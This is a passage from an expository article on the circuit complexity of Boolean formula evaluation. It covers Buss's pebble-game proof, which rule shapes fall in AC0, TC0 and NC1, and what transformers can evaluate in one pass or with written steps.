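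The circuit has to count the leaves under each operator to find G, and counting takes logarithmic depth. It then has to repeat this within the pieces, for about log n rounds. If the rounds run one after another, the total depth is about log² n. For a formula with a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, before constant factors. Buss and colleagues say only that a direct implementation "seems to require" this depth, because nobody had ruled out a cleverer implementation that needs less.

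Other early approaches also led to circuits of depth log² n. Lynch (1977), in *Log space recognition and translation of parenthesis languages*, showed that a machine can evaluate formulas with a logarithmic amount of working memory, enough to store a few positions in the formula but not a list of intermediate results. Borodin had shown that circuits of depth log² n can do anything such a machine can. *A Unified Method for Placing Problems in Polylogarithmic Depth* (Krebs, Limaye and Ludwig, 2017) reports that Cook conjectured Lynch's bound was the best possible. In 1985 Miller and Reif introduced tree contraction, a parallel method that repeatedly shrinks the tree, but as a circuit it also had depth log² n.

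In the mid-1980s Cook and Gupta, and independently Ramachandran, reduced the depth to log n × log log n. For a million symbols that is about 86, again ignoring constant factors. In 1987 Buss removed the log log n factor with an algorithm that runs in logarithmic time on an alternating machine, which can make two kinds of choice. At an existential choice the machine accepts if at least one option leads to acceptance, and at a universal choice only if all of them do. Ruzzo had already shown that alternating machines with this time limit solve exactly the problems in NC1. Apart from constant factors, nobody can improve on Buss's bound, because the output may depend on every leaf. Cook's conjecture could now be true only if logarithmic memory and logarithmic depth are equally powerful.

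### A game about the value of a formula

Buss and colleagues present the algorithm as a game between the Pebbler, who claims that the formula is true, and the Challenger, who disputes it. The Pebbler places pebbles on subformulas and labels each pebble 0 or 1 to claim that the subformula has that value. The first pebble labels the whole formula 1. After each of the Pebbler's moves, the Challenger disputes either a pebble just placed or the claim already in dispute. The game ends once every direct input of the disputed subformula has a pebble. The Pebbler wins if applying the subformula's operator to its inputs' labels gives the disputed label. A leaf has no inputs, so the Pebbler wins a dispute over a leaf if the label equals the leaf's actual value.

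The Pebbler can force a win exactly when the formula is true. If the formula is true, the Pebbler wins by labelling everything correctly. If it is false, the opening claim is wrong, and the Challenger wins by always disputing a wrong label with no wrong label beneath it.

The game lasts about log n rounds if the Pebbler always chooses a subformula that splits the disputed part roughly in half. If the Challenger disputes the new pebble, only that subformula remains in dispute. If the Challenger stays with the old claim, the new label counts as settled, and the subformula under it is removed from the dispute. Either way, the disputed part shrinks by at least a third. But naming an arbitrary subformula takes about log n bits, or 20 in a formula with a million symbols, so a machine that records the moves again needs log² n steps.

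Buss's solution was to let only a few places receive pebbles in each round, so that a few bits are enough to describe a move. As Krebs and colleagues explain, a logarithmic-depth circuit cannot inspect the formula to choose a good place to cut, and has to cut at places that depend only on the input's length. To make such cuts work, the circuit first rewrites the formula with each operator after its operands and the longer operand first. The refund rule from the opening example, A AND (NOT B OR C OR D), becomes

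B NOT C OR D OR A AND.

This string has eight symbols, and every subformula is an unbroken run that ends with its operator. For instance, symbols 1 to 4 represent NOT B OR C. The circuit finds each symbol's new position by counting and adding, which it can do in logarithmic depth. If the length is not a power of two, the circuit pads the end of the string with NOTs and negates the answer if it added an odd number of them.

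From then on the players work within an interval of the string, which starts as the whole string and halves in each round:

1. The players divide the interval into quarters. In each quarter they find the largest subformula that contains the quarter's first symbol and ends within the quarter. These four subformulas are the only places for pebbles.
2. The Pebbler labels those of the four that belong to the disputed subformula, except any that already lie under a pebble within it. If one of the four is the disputed subformula itself, the Pebbler has to repeat its old label.
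3. The Challenger disputes one of these labels. If it lies in the first or second quarter, the next interval is the left half of the current one. If it lies in the third quarter, the next interval is the middle half, and if it lies in the fourth, the right half.

In the case from the opening example, only the doctor's note is missing, so A, B and D are 1 and C is 0. The Pebbler first labels the whole formula 1, and the Challenger disputes that label. The four places are now NOT B, NOT B OR C, NOT B OR C OR D, and the whole formula. The Pebbler labels them 0, 0, 1 and 1.

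Suppose the Challenger disputes the third label, the claim that the passenger either caught the flight or had an excuse. The next interval is symbols 3 to 6, so each quarter is a single symbol. NOT B OR C already has its pebble, so the Pebbler adds only a 1 on D and repeats the disputed 1. If the Challenger disputes D, the Pebbler wins because D is 1. If the Challenger keeps disputing the larger claim, the Pebbler also wins, because the labels beneath it are 0 and 1, and their OR is 1.

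Suppose the airline had not moved the departure, so D is 0 and no refund was due. The Pebbler still has to open with a 1. If the Pebbler labels NOT B OR C OR D with a 0, the Challenger disputes the whole formula, since an AND with a 0 below it cannot be 1. If the Pebbler labels it 1, the Challenger disputes that label. The Pebbler must then either put a false 1 on D or admit that D is 0, which leaves two 0s under an OR labelled 1. A false label on NOT B or on NOT B OR C fails in the same way.

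Putting the longer operand first makes it safe to halve the interval. Buss and colleagues prove that after each round, every part of the disputed subformula to the left of the new interval already lies under a pebble. The game therefore takes at most log₂ n + 1 rounds, which is four for the refund rule and 21 for a formula with about a million symbols. Recording a round takes ten bits. Each of the four places needs one bit for whether it received a pebble and one for the label, and the Challenger's choice needs two.

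The circuit represents each choice by the Pebbler as an OR, because one winning option is enough, and each choice by the Challenger as an AND, because the Pebbler must win against every challenge. A round has at most 16 combinations of labels and four challenges, so it adds a fixed number of layers and has at most 64 continuations. The number of possible games therefore grows polynomially, no faster than about n⁶. For each possible game, another circuit of logarithmic depth checks that the moves were legal and that the Pebbler won.

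Later authors simplified the proof. Buss (1993), in *Algorithms for Boolean formula evaluation and for tree-contraction*, gave an algorithm that does not need the longer operand to come first. Ganardi and Lohrey (2017), in *A universal tree balancing theorem*, returned to Spira's approach and proved that TC0 circuits can do the balancing. Finding the cuts, which once seemed to need depth log² n, therefore takes only a constant number of layers if the circuit has majority gates. Every known method still needs logarithmic depth to evaluate the balanced formula.

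### Why every NC1 problem reduces to formula evaluation

The game places formula evaluation in NC1. To prove it NC1-complete, one must also translate every other NC1 problem into it.

For inputs of length n, any problem in NC1 has a circuit of two-input gates with depth at most c × log₂ n, for some constant c. In this circuit one gate may feed several others, which a formula does not allow. Barrington and Maciel remove the sharing by giving each wire its own copy of the gate it comes from, together with everything below that gate. The depth stays the same, and a tree of two-input gates with depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so the resulting formula has at most n^c leaves, which is polynomial in n. This bound relies on the depth being logarithmic. A circuit of depth 100 could expand into a formula with 2^100 leaves, so the same translation doesn't work for the circuit value problem, where the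 circuit can have any depth.

The translation then writes the actual input bits at the leaves. The resulting formula contains only constants and operators and is true exactly when the original circuit outputs 1.

Parity, for example, is true when an odd number of boxes are ticked. For two boxes x and y, the formula is (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). If x is ticked and y is not, the translation produces (1 AND 1) OR (0 AND 0), which is true. For four boxes, the two-box formula for one pair replaces x, and the formula for the other pair replaces y. Doubling the number of boxes adds two levels and quadruples the number of leaves, so with 1,024 boxes the formula has 20 levels and 1,048,576 leaves. It cannot be made much smaller using only ANDs, ORs and NOTs, since Beame and Biswal cite a proof that such a formula for parity needs a number of leaves proportional to the square of the number of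 boxes.

The translation also has to be simple enough for AC0 circuits. Buss and colleagues achieve this by making every formula perfectly balanced, so that a symbol's position determines its place in the tree. A balanced formula with s levels has exactly 2^(s+2) − 3 symbols, counting parentheses. With two levels that is 13 symbols, as in ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)). The main operator is the seventh symbol, the left half occupies positions 2 to 6, and the right half occupies positions 8 to 12. To find a symbol, the translator converts its position into a sequence of left and right turns and follows the same turns through the original computation. This takes logarithmic time and doesn't require writing out the rest of the formula, so the translator can produce all the symbols in parallel.

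This translation produces only balanced formulas, so formula evaluation is NC1-complete even when the formulas are all balanced. Lopsided formulas made the upper bound difficult to prove, but they don't put the problem in a higher complexity class.

### Depth is not total work

An ordinary computer can easily evaluate a formula. A rule with twelve leaf checks takes eleven ANDs and ORs, and a formula with a million leaves takes a fraction of a second. The theorem concerns only how many of the operations must be done one after another.

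Reducing the depth often increases the number of operations. The circuit built from the game considers about n⁶ possible games, while the clerk's method uses n − 1 operations. Brent's method needs far fewer operations than this circuit. Brent proved that p processors can evaluate an expression of n numbers, joined by additions and multiplications, in 4 log₂ n + 2(n − 1)/p steps. For 1,000 numbers and 100 processors, this is about 60 steps. With a single processor the bound is about 2,038 steps, while working upwards from the leaves takes 999. In *Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Dynamic Expression Evaluation and Context-Free Recognition* (1989), Gibbons and Rytter later achieved logarithmic time with only n / log n processors, which keeps the total work proportional to n.

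In practice, formulas are often too short for rebalancing to help. Brent cited a study in which Knuth found that most expressions in real FORTRAN programs had only a few operands. Many written rules are equally short, and rebalancing saved only three levels even for the nine-leaf chain.

Buss's theorem also requires the formula to be written as a single string, as Ganardi and Lohrey stress, with its structure visible from the parentheses or the order of the symbols. If each operator is instead stored with only the locations of its operands, evaluation becomes complete for logarithmic memory, a class that contains NC1 and may be larger. The circuit then has to follow one reference after another to determine how the parts fit together. A rulebook whose clauses refer to one another by number has this second form until someone writes it out as one formula.

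## Which rule shapes are hard to combine

Formula evaluation is NC1-complete when formulas can have any shape. Most rules a grader meets have a more limited shape, and much weaker circuits can often combine their leaf answers. The table lists the shapes roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Shape of the rule | Example | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat conjunction | identity checked, amount stated, consent obtained | AC0, one gate | An AND gate takes any number of inputs |
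| Nesting depth of at most k | the flexible-fare refund rule, with k = 3 | AC0, about k layers | Each layer of the formula becomes a layer of gates |
| Exception chain of any length | A unless B unless C unless D ... | AC0, two layers | The first condition that fails decides the result |
| Chain of reversals | each successful appeal reverses the decision | TC0 | The result depends on whether the number of reversals is odd |
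| Threshold or total | at least 5 of 12 boxes; household income below a limit | TC0 | Majority gates can count and add |
| Status that events keep changing | an account that moves among five or more statuses | up to NC1-complete | Rearranging five statuses can imitate any formula |
| Branching nesting that grows with the rule | every exception has two exceptions of its own | NC1-complete | Balanced formulas can express every NC1 problem |
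| Clauses that many other clauses reuse | definitions that cite other definitions | P-complete | Copying the clauses out can make the formula exponentially longer |

Each line describes a family of rules that can grow without limit. For example, "at least 5 of 12" represents the family "at least t of n".

### Rules of limited depth

Each alternation between AND and OR takes one layer of gates, so a family of rules nested at most k deep needs about k layers, however many leaf checks they contain.

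Many policies with exceptions fit this description. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce safety policies, observes that policies are "rarely flat collections of independent rules" and tests two ways rules interact. An exception can waive a base rule, sometimes only if the case meets another standard instead. This is b OR (e AND s), where b is the base rule, e is the exception and s is the other standard. A conditional rule adds a requirement r in some context c, which is (NOT c) OR r. Joining such rules with AND gives a formula of depth three, however many rules there are.

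### Why long exception chains stay shallow

An exception chain seems to be the obvious case of deep nesting, since every "unless" adds a layer. With conditions x1 to xk, the chain is

E1 = x1 AND NOT E2,
E2 = x2 AND NOT E3,

and so on down to Ek = xk.

Suppose x_i is the first false condition, counting from the top. Then E_i is false, because it requires x_i. The level above it is true, because its condition is true and its exception is false. The next level up is false, because its condition and exception are both true. The values alternate up to the top, so E1 is true exactly when i is even. If all k conditions are true, the same rule holds with i = k + 1, as though the chain ended with one more exception that never applies.

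A longer airline rule is to refund flexible fares, unless the passenger has flown one leg, unless the airline cancelled the rest of the trip, unless it rebooked the passenger for the same day, unless the new flight arrived more than five hours late. Suppose a passenger flew one leg of a flexible ticket and the airline cancelled the rest without rebooking. The fourth condition, same-day rebooking, is the first to fail, and four is even, so the refund is due. If the airline did rebook the passenger and the new flight was on time, the fifth condition, the late arrival, is the first to fail, and no refund is due. The grader never has to check the conditions after the first false one.

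A circuit can do this in two layers. It uses one AND gate for each even position, and joins these gates with an OR:

E1 = (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4) OR ...

If k is odd, the last AND requires all k conditions. The circuit doesn't have to count, because its builder already knows which positions are even. For 20 conditions, the new formula has ten ANDs and 110 leaves, and its nesting depth is two instead of 19. The number of leaves grows only quadratically, at about k²/4.

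Nesting depth alone therefore doesn't show how hard a rule is to combine. Language models can also give wrong answers on easy rules. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report failures on chains only three levels deep, though most of the failures they retested a month later had disappeared.

### Chains that pass up one bit

The levels of a chain can take other forms, such as "x OR whatever the rest of the chain gives". Every level receives one bit from below and passes one bit up. Once the grader knows the level's own leaf answer, the level can do only one of four things: always pass up 0, always pass up 1, copy the bit it receives, or reverse it.

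To evaluate the chain, the grader finds the highest level that ignores the bit from below, then reverses that level's value once for each reversing level above it. In an exception chain, every level above the highest false condition reverses, so the position of that condition gives the number of reversals. Position is also enough for any other fixed pattern of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, because the pattern determines which levels reverse when they don't settle the result themselves. All these chains stay in AC0.

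The rule "each successful appeal reverses the decision" requires computing parity, which TC0 circuits can do but AC0 circuits cannot. The leaf answer at each level determines whether that level copies or reverses the decision, so the final decision depends on whether the number of successful appeals is odd.

AC0 circuits with added parity gates can evaluate any chain that passes up a single bit. This follows from Barrington and Thérien (1988), who matched circuit classes with monoids. A monoid is a set of operations that includes "do nothing" and the result of doing any two of its operations in succession. The four one-bit functions form a monoid. Ojha and Tewari (2018), in *Circuit Complexity of Bounded Planar Cutwidth Graph Matching*, set out the correspondence class by class. AC0 matches the monoids that contain no non-trivial group, meaning a set of two or more operations that can each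 be undone by an operation in the set. If the size of every group in the monoid is a power of two, AC0 circuits with parity gates are enough. (Ojha and Tewari say the 1988 paper doesn't state this second case, but that it follows from the proof.) The only non-trivial group among the four functions consists of "copy" and "reverse", and its size is two.

The same theory gives another reason why exception chains are easy. Two adjacent levels together compute x1 AND NOT (x2 AND NOT w), where w is the bit from the level below. The pair outputs 0 if x1 is false, 1 if x1 is true and x2 is false, and w if both are true. A pair never flips w, so treating the levels in pairs removes the group.

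### Statuses that change with each event

Some rules refer to a status that many events can change, as in "refund only if the account is in good standing at the end of the log". Each event acts as one level of a chain that carries a status instead of a bit. If the status can only move forward, such as from open to under review to closed, no event can undo another and the rule stays in AC0.

If events can rearrange the statuses freely, the difficulty depends on the number of statuses. With up to four, constant-depth circuits that can compute remainders, such as TC0 circuits, are enough. With five, the problem becomes NC1-complete. Barrington and Maciel give the construction, which Barrington discovered in the 1980s. To imitate "A AND B", the log contains four steps: a rearrangement that takes place only if A holds, another that takes place only if B holds, and then the reverse of each in the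 same order. If either condition is false, the remaining steps cancel out and the statuses return to their original order. If both hold, the two rearrangements interfere with each other and leave the statuses in a new order.

Repeating the construction within itself imitates nested formulas. A formula with d levels of two-input gates becomes at most 4^d steps, so five levels take up to 1,024. With only four statuses, this repetition stops working after a few rounds because everything cancels out. Adding more statuses doesn't make the problem harder than NC1 as long as their number is fixed, because Barrington and Thérien's correspondence, recounted in *The Power of Programs over Monoids in J* (2019), matches NC1 with all finite monoids.

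A rule can therefore be hard to combine even if it contains no "unless". Real logs may not come near this limit, because most events in a customer's account open or close something rather than shuffle five statuses.

### Thresholds and totals

Whether a threshold rule is in AC0 depends on how fast the threshold grows with the number of boxes, n. "At least 5 of n boxes" is in AC0 because the number of possible sets of five grows only as n⁵. But 100 boxes already have about 75 million such sets, so a majority gate is far more practical. "At least half of the boxes" is outside AC0 because its threshold grows in proportion to n.

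Tax law contains thresholds of this second type. In the statutes that Holzenberger and colleagues simplified, one test of marital status is whether a household was a child's main home for more than half of the tax year. One majority gate with 365 inputs, one for each day, can decide this. The nine simplified sections contain 62 provisions that refer to time and 55 that involve arithmetic.

AC0 circuits can compare one income with a limit or add two incomes, but they cannot add lists of arbitrary length. If they could, they could compute the parity of a list of 0s and 1s, which is the last binary digit of its sum, and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. TC0 circuits can add such lists, so the rule "the household's total income is below the limit" is in TC0.

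### Branching and reused clauses

Exception chains are easy because each exception has at most one exception of its own. Suppose instead that each has two:

E = x AND NOT E' AND NOT E''.

If E' and E'' each have two further exceptions, and so on, the rule becomes a tree. A false condition now settles only its own branch, so the grader still has to evaluate the others. With ten levels of clauses, the tree has 1,023 conditions but a nesting depth of only nine, less than half that of the 20-condition chain. Yet the trees are the hard family. Evaluation is NC1-complete even for balanced formulas, and one can translate those formulas into trees of this form. AC0 circuits therefore cannot evaluate all such trees, and TC0 circuits probably cannot either.

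Clauses in a rulebook may also share an exception. If clause 20 is an exception to both clause 12 and clause 15, the rule's diagram is a circuit instead of a tree. If every clause reads "applies unless either of these two other clauses applies", each clause is a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any circuit. Deciding whether clause 1 applies is then the circuit value problem, the problem of finding a given circuit's output on given inputs.

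This problem is P-complete. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and every one of them translates into a circuit value problem. Buss and colleagues point out that the problem is therefore outside NC unless P equals NC. NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. Most researchers believe that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it.

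The circuit value problem is easy for an ordinary program. The program evaluates the clauses in order, starting with those that cite no others, and stores each result for use in later clauses. A thousand clauses with two citations each take about a thousand steps, but many of these steps may have to wait for earlier ones.

Copying each cited clause into the clauses that cite it would turn the circuit back into a formula, but the formula can be much larger. Suppose that clause 1 cites clauses 2 and 3, clause 2 cites clauses 3 and 4, and so on, and that clauses 29 and 30 are leaf checks. The formula for clause 1 then has 832,040 leaves. If citations go only three deep and no clause cites more than five others, copying produces at most 125 leaves. Growth alone doesn't prove that a rule is hard. Each clause in the 30-clause example needs only the two answers below it, so the rulebook is a chain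 that carries two bits, or four statuses, and TC0 circuits can evaluate it. The full difficulty can appear only when citations reach further.

Such references are common in law. In the simplified tax statutes, 34 subsections explicitly refer to another section and 44 do so implicitly, for example by using a term that another section defines. One paragraph applies two others with $750 in place of $600, so a grader has to evaluate those two again with the new amount rather than reuse their stored results.

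A rulebook can also contain a loop. If clause 4 applies unless clause 9 does, and clause 9 applies unless clause 4 does, either clause could apply without the other. Circuits have no loops, so the grader has to determine which clause takes priority before evaluating anything.

### Flattening a rule, and when it explodes

A grader may want to rewrite a nested rule with fewer layers. With the NOTs at the leaves, the refund rule is h OR (f AND (NOT u OR c OR m)). Multiplying out the AND gives four alternative routes to a refund:

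h OR (f AND NOT u) OR (f AND c) OR (f AND m).

Multiplying out the first OR instead gives two requirements that must both hold:

(h OR f) AND (h OR NOT u OR c OR m).

Both versions have depth two and are barely longer than the original. The second also works as a checklist, although each item is an OR.

Other rules become far longer. Suppose a bank asks a new customer for one document from each of n pairs, such as a passport or a driving licence, and a utility bill or a bank statement. The rule is

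(a1 OR b1) AND (a2 OR b2) AND ... AND (an OR bn).

A rule that requires at least one document from each of n pairs has 2n leaves. Written as a list of alternatives, the rule needs one alternative for every way of choosing a document from each pair, which makes 2^n. With ten pairs, the nested rule has 20 leaves, while the list has 1,024 alternatives of ten leaves each.

No shorter list of alternatives expresses the same rule. There are 2^n possible customers who bring exactly one document from every pair, and each must satisfy at least one alternative on the list. If two of them satisfied the same alternative, it could not mention either document of a pair on which they differ, because each has the document the other lacks. A customer with the same papers as one of them, but neither document from that pair, would then also satisfy the alternative, and the bank would accept an incomplete application.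 Each of the 2^n customers therefore needs a separate alternative.

The bank's rule already had depth two, so it doesn't need rewriting. But Sipser and Håstad showed in the 1980s that for any fixed depth k, some rules need exponentially more gates when rewritten with k − 1 layers. Exception chains avoid this growth because they don't branch.

Many legal provisions seem to split into a manageable number of cases. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides 2,290 provisions from laws and company policies into branches, with separate branches for general rules and their exceptions, and finds an average of 3.94 branches per provision. The branches keep their own ANDs and ORs, so they are not completely flat. The paper classes 36 percent of the provisions as mostly linear, 27 percent as having one layer of exceptions and 37 percent as more deeply nested. The researchers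 favoured provisions with exceptions when they chose the sample, so law in general is probably less nested. The levels may also reflect other kinds of complexity as well as exceptions, because the last two groups contain 1,456 provisions, but only about 500 of the smaller units into which the researchers split the text have an explicit exclusion.

### A fixed rulebook and rules supplied as input

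A grader who applies one airline's refund rule all year evaluates the same formula on different cases. The rule has five leaf checks, so a table with 32 rows lists every possible result. Any fixed rule with m leaf checks has such a table with 2^m rows, so the complexity classes don't distinguish one fixed rule from another.

A general-purpose judge that receives a different company's policy with each log faces a different problem, because the rule is part of the input. Moshe Vardi drew this distinction for database queries in 1982. Data complexity measures how difficulty grows with the database while the query stays fixed, and combined complexity measures how it grows with both. In grading, the rule corresponds to the query and the log to the database. If rule formulas can have any shape, the combined complexity of grading is the same as the complexity of the formula value problem.

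A fixed rule can still have a growing number of leaf checks if it contains quantifiers, which are words such as "every" or "some". "Every household member is a resident" is an AND with one leaf check per member. "Every household member has some proof of income" is an AND over the members, with an OR over the documents for each member. A household of six with 20 documents gives 120 leaf checks, and a larger household adds inputs to the gates but no layers. The rule "before every refund, the agent confirmed the customer's identity" has the same structure, with an AND over the refunds in the log and an OR over the messages before each one.

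A fixed rule has a fixed number of quantifiers, and each adds at most one circuit layer, so the rule's data complexity is in AC0. Barrington and Maciel state the general result that AC0 and formulas with quantifiers over input positions have equal power. The condition "at least half of the household members" can't be written as such a formula and needs TC0, as does computing the household's total income.

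The problem becomes much harder if the rules can contain ever more quantifiers. Ten nested quantifiers over a household of six give 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations to check. The combined complexity of checking such rules, as Vardi defines it, is PSPACE-complete, which means the task is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

A judge that receives a rule as text also has to work out its structure. A constant-depth circuit is enough if the brackets never nest more than k deep and the NOTs are already at the leaves. Stacked negations can be harder. "It is not the case that it is not the case that the fare is flexible" has nesting depth zero once the NOTs have been moved to the leaf. But to move them, the circuit must determine whether there is an odd number of them, which is the parity problem again if the stack can be any length.

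### Flat lists with deep items

A checklist is shallow only if its items are shallow. Suppose a grader's list reads "identity checked, refund due, amount stated". The list is written as a flat conjunction, but its second item stands for the whole refund rule, which is a formula of depth three. The AND that joins the items adds another level, so the checklist has depth four.

A one-line item can also require counting. Checking "The agent's refunds this month stayed below $5,000" means adding up a list of payments, which needs TC0. Other items are harder. Suppose an item reads "the customer is not a blocked company", and a register defines some companies as blocked if both of their owners are blocked and others if either owner is. Owners can be companies too, and one company can own many others. Checking that item is then a circuit value problem, and the AND at the top adds almost no difficulty.

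A grader therefore has to write such items out in full before looking the rule up in the table.

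## What a model can combine in one pass and with written steps

A single-pass judge is a language model that reads the rule and the log and gives its verdict immediately. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first computes, for every position, a weighted average of numbers from other positions, and a small network at that position then processes the result.

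The model processes all positions at the same time, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in one pass. The developers choose that number before training.

### Why one pass stays within TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its numbers have only about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Such a transformer can therefore compute only functions in TC0.

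The whole transformer stack has constant circuit depth because each layer becomes a fixed number of circuit layers. The small network at each position receives a fixed number of values, so its input has at most c × log₂ n bits for some constant c, and those bits form at most n^c patterns. A circuit can store the right output for each pattern in a table of polynomial size and look it up in a few layers of gates. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which majority gates can do in constant depth.

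Unless TC0 equals NC1, TC0 circuits cannot evaluate all formulas, so every log-precision transformer gets some formulas wrong in one pass. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which applies the TC0 bound to models that track what a student has learned, points out that any proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would also show that these transformers cannot solve it in one pass.

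Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that one could also argue in the other direction, from a transformer's performance to a problem's complexity. Researchers could train a transformer on a problem they believe separates TC0 from NC1, such as formula evaluation. If it generalised perfectly to instances harder than those it was trained on, this would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

The limit on precision is essential because one number with unlimited precision could encode the whole log. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on infinite precision. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. By comparison, log₂ n is 11 for the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read and about 20 for a million tokens.

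### What the bound leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it implies that the model gets some formulas wrong, but the model may still be right about nearly all the formulas it is given. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit. Any particular model must make errors beyond some length, but the theorem doesn't give that length. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small.

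The bound also assumes a fixed number of layers and a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that uses more layers for longer inputs or one that writes intermediate results and reads them again.

A transformer limited to TC0 can still follow many instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed one that takes an input and the description of a constant-depth threshold circuit, and correctly evaluates the circuit on that input. A judge that receives a different rule with each log has a similar task, as long as the rules' nesting depth stays below a fixed limit.

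### One layer for each level of nesting

Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) show in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* how a transformer can evaluate a formula with about one layer for each level of the tree. They represent "true" as the pair (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), then give each OR the same pair as "true" and each AND the same pair as "false". Each operator takes the value of the operand that best matches its own pair, so an OR becomes true if any operand is true, and an AND becomes false if any operand is false, as the two operators require. A NOT needs a slightly more complicated setup.

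Attention suits this matching because it compares one position with many others at once. The first layer evaluates all the operators at the lowest level of the tree. Their values become the leaves for the next layer, which evaluates the level above. A tree of depth L takes about L layers, however many leaves it has.

The flexible-fare refund rule is h OR (f AND (NOT u OR c OR m)). The passenger in the earlier example has a flexible ticket, flew the outbound leg, fell ill and has a doctor's letter. In the first layer, the inner OR has inputs 0, 0 and 1, so it outputs 1. In the second layer, both inputs to the AND are 1, so it outputs 1. In the third layer, the top OR's inputs are h, which is 0, and the 1 from the AND, so it outputs 1 and the refund was due.

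This construction takes a tree as input instead of a sentence. The numbers that mark each position already contain the node's label, its parent's label and its depth. A judge that receives the policy as text is not given this information.

Yehudai and colleagues use the TC0 bound to show that, under the same assumption, no constant number of layers is enough for all trees, even if the model's size grows polynomially with the tree's. About log₂ n layers are enough for a balanced tree with n nodes.

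A recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and carries a memory forward, is limited instead by how many results it must store for later use. That number depends on the order of the input. For a balanced tree in a bad order, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the memory must grow in proportion to n. In the best order, each operator follows its operands, and the operand that needs more memory comes first. The memory then grows only with the tree's memory rank. A leaf has rank 0, and an operator with two operands has the higher of their ranks, or one more if the ranks are equal. An exception chain has rank 1 at any length, while a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has rank 10.

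### Writing the steps out

When a model writes a token and then reads it back, it makes another pass through all its layers. Written reasoning therefore lets a model with a fixed number of layers take more steps in sequence, but only if it writes enough tokens.

Yehudai and colleagues cite a proof by Li and others that about log n written tokens are too few to take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. A circuit doesn't have to generate the tokens one at a time, because it can check every text the model might write. With two possible symbols and 20 tokens, there are about a million such texts, and their number grows only polynomially with n. For each text, the circuit checks in parallel whether the model would write each token given the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the verdict that follows it.

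A transformer with only two layers can evaluate a tree of n nodes if it writes n tokens. In the construction by Yehudai and colleagues, the model works from the bottom of the tree upwards and writes the value of one operator at a time, so each pass needs to combine only values from the input or values the model has already written. For the passenger with the doctor's letter, it would write the value of the inner OR, then the AND, then the top OR.

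It is an open question whether some number of tokens between log n and n would be enough. If the model's precision is also fixed, instead of growing with log n, a result by Amiri and others implies that the number of tokens must grow in proportion to n.

An earlier construction by Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had a model evaluate arithmetic expressions by rewriting the whole expression after each step. In logic, the same method would turn "1 AND (0 OR 1)" into "1 AND 1" and then into "1". An expression with n symbols takes about n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + ... tokens, which grows as n². For 1,000 symbols that is about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for the shorter method. However, the shorter method relies on position labels that already describe the tree, while Feng's model reads an ordinary expression with parentheses.

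Written steps can also handle rulebooks whose clauses reuse one another's results. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can simulate a circuit with T gates. A rulebook with a thousand clauses, each of which applies unless either of two others does, would therefore take roughly a thousand tokens, although evaluating such rulebooks in general is P-complete. Written steps are slow because the model has to write the tokens one after another, whereas a deep transformer evaluates a whole level of the tree at once.

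### Repeating the layers

A model can also gain depth without writing anything by passing its activations through the same block of layers several times, which is called looping. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that a transformer can evaluate any formula of length N if it repeats a block about log N times. As in Buss's circuit, the formula has to be in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its operands.

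This model finds the tree for itself. At each position, it counts the values so far and subtracts the number of ANDs and ORs so far. For the refund rule from the opening example, the result is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | B | NOT | C | OR | D | OR | A | AND |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The right operand of an AND or OR ends just before the operator. The left operand ends at the most recent earlier position with the same count as the operator. For the final AND, the right operand is A and the left operand ends at the OR in position 6. A transformer can do this counting in a fixed number of layers.

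The loop then runs a pebble game that Rytter described in 1985. Unlike the game between the Pebbler and the Challenger, it has no opponents. Placing a pebble simply means filling in an operator's value. Each round has three steps:

1. If an operator knows one of its two operands, that operand may settle the result, as a 1 does for an OR. Otherwise the operator will have the same value as its other operand, so it points to that operand.
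2. If an operator points to another operator that is itself pointing further down, it adopts that operator's pointer.
3. If an operator points to something with a known value, it fills in its own value.

The time savings come from the second step. In a long chain such as a AND (b OR (c AND ...)), every operator has a leaf as one of its operands, so all the operators can start pointing at the same time. The pointers that haven't stopped reach two levels down after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third. The proof uses a number of rounds equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of nodes, rounded up, plus one. A chain with 1,000 operators takes 12 rounds, and a formula with a million symbols takes 21.

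Jerad and colleagues also study padding, which means adding blank symbols to the end of the input as extra workspace. Their postfix method doesn't need any, because each operator can store its value at its own position. Padding alone does not get a model past the TC0 bound, because a polynomial number of blanks makes the corresponding circuit wider but not deeper. A judge that writes a page of dots before its verdict gains no extra sequential steps unless it also writes down intermediate results.

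### How far real rules are from the limit

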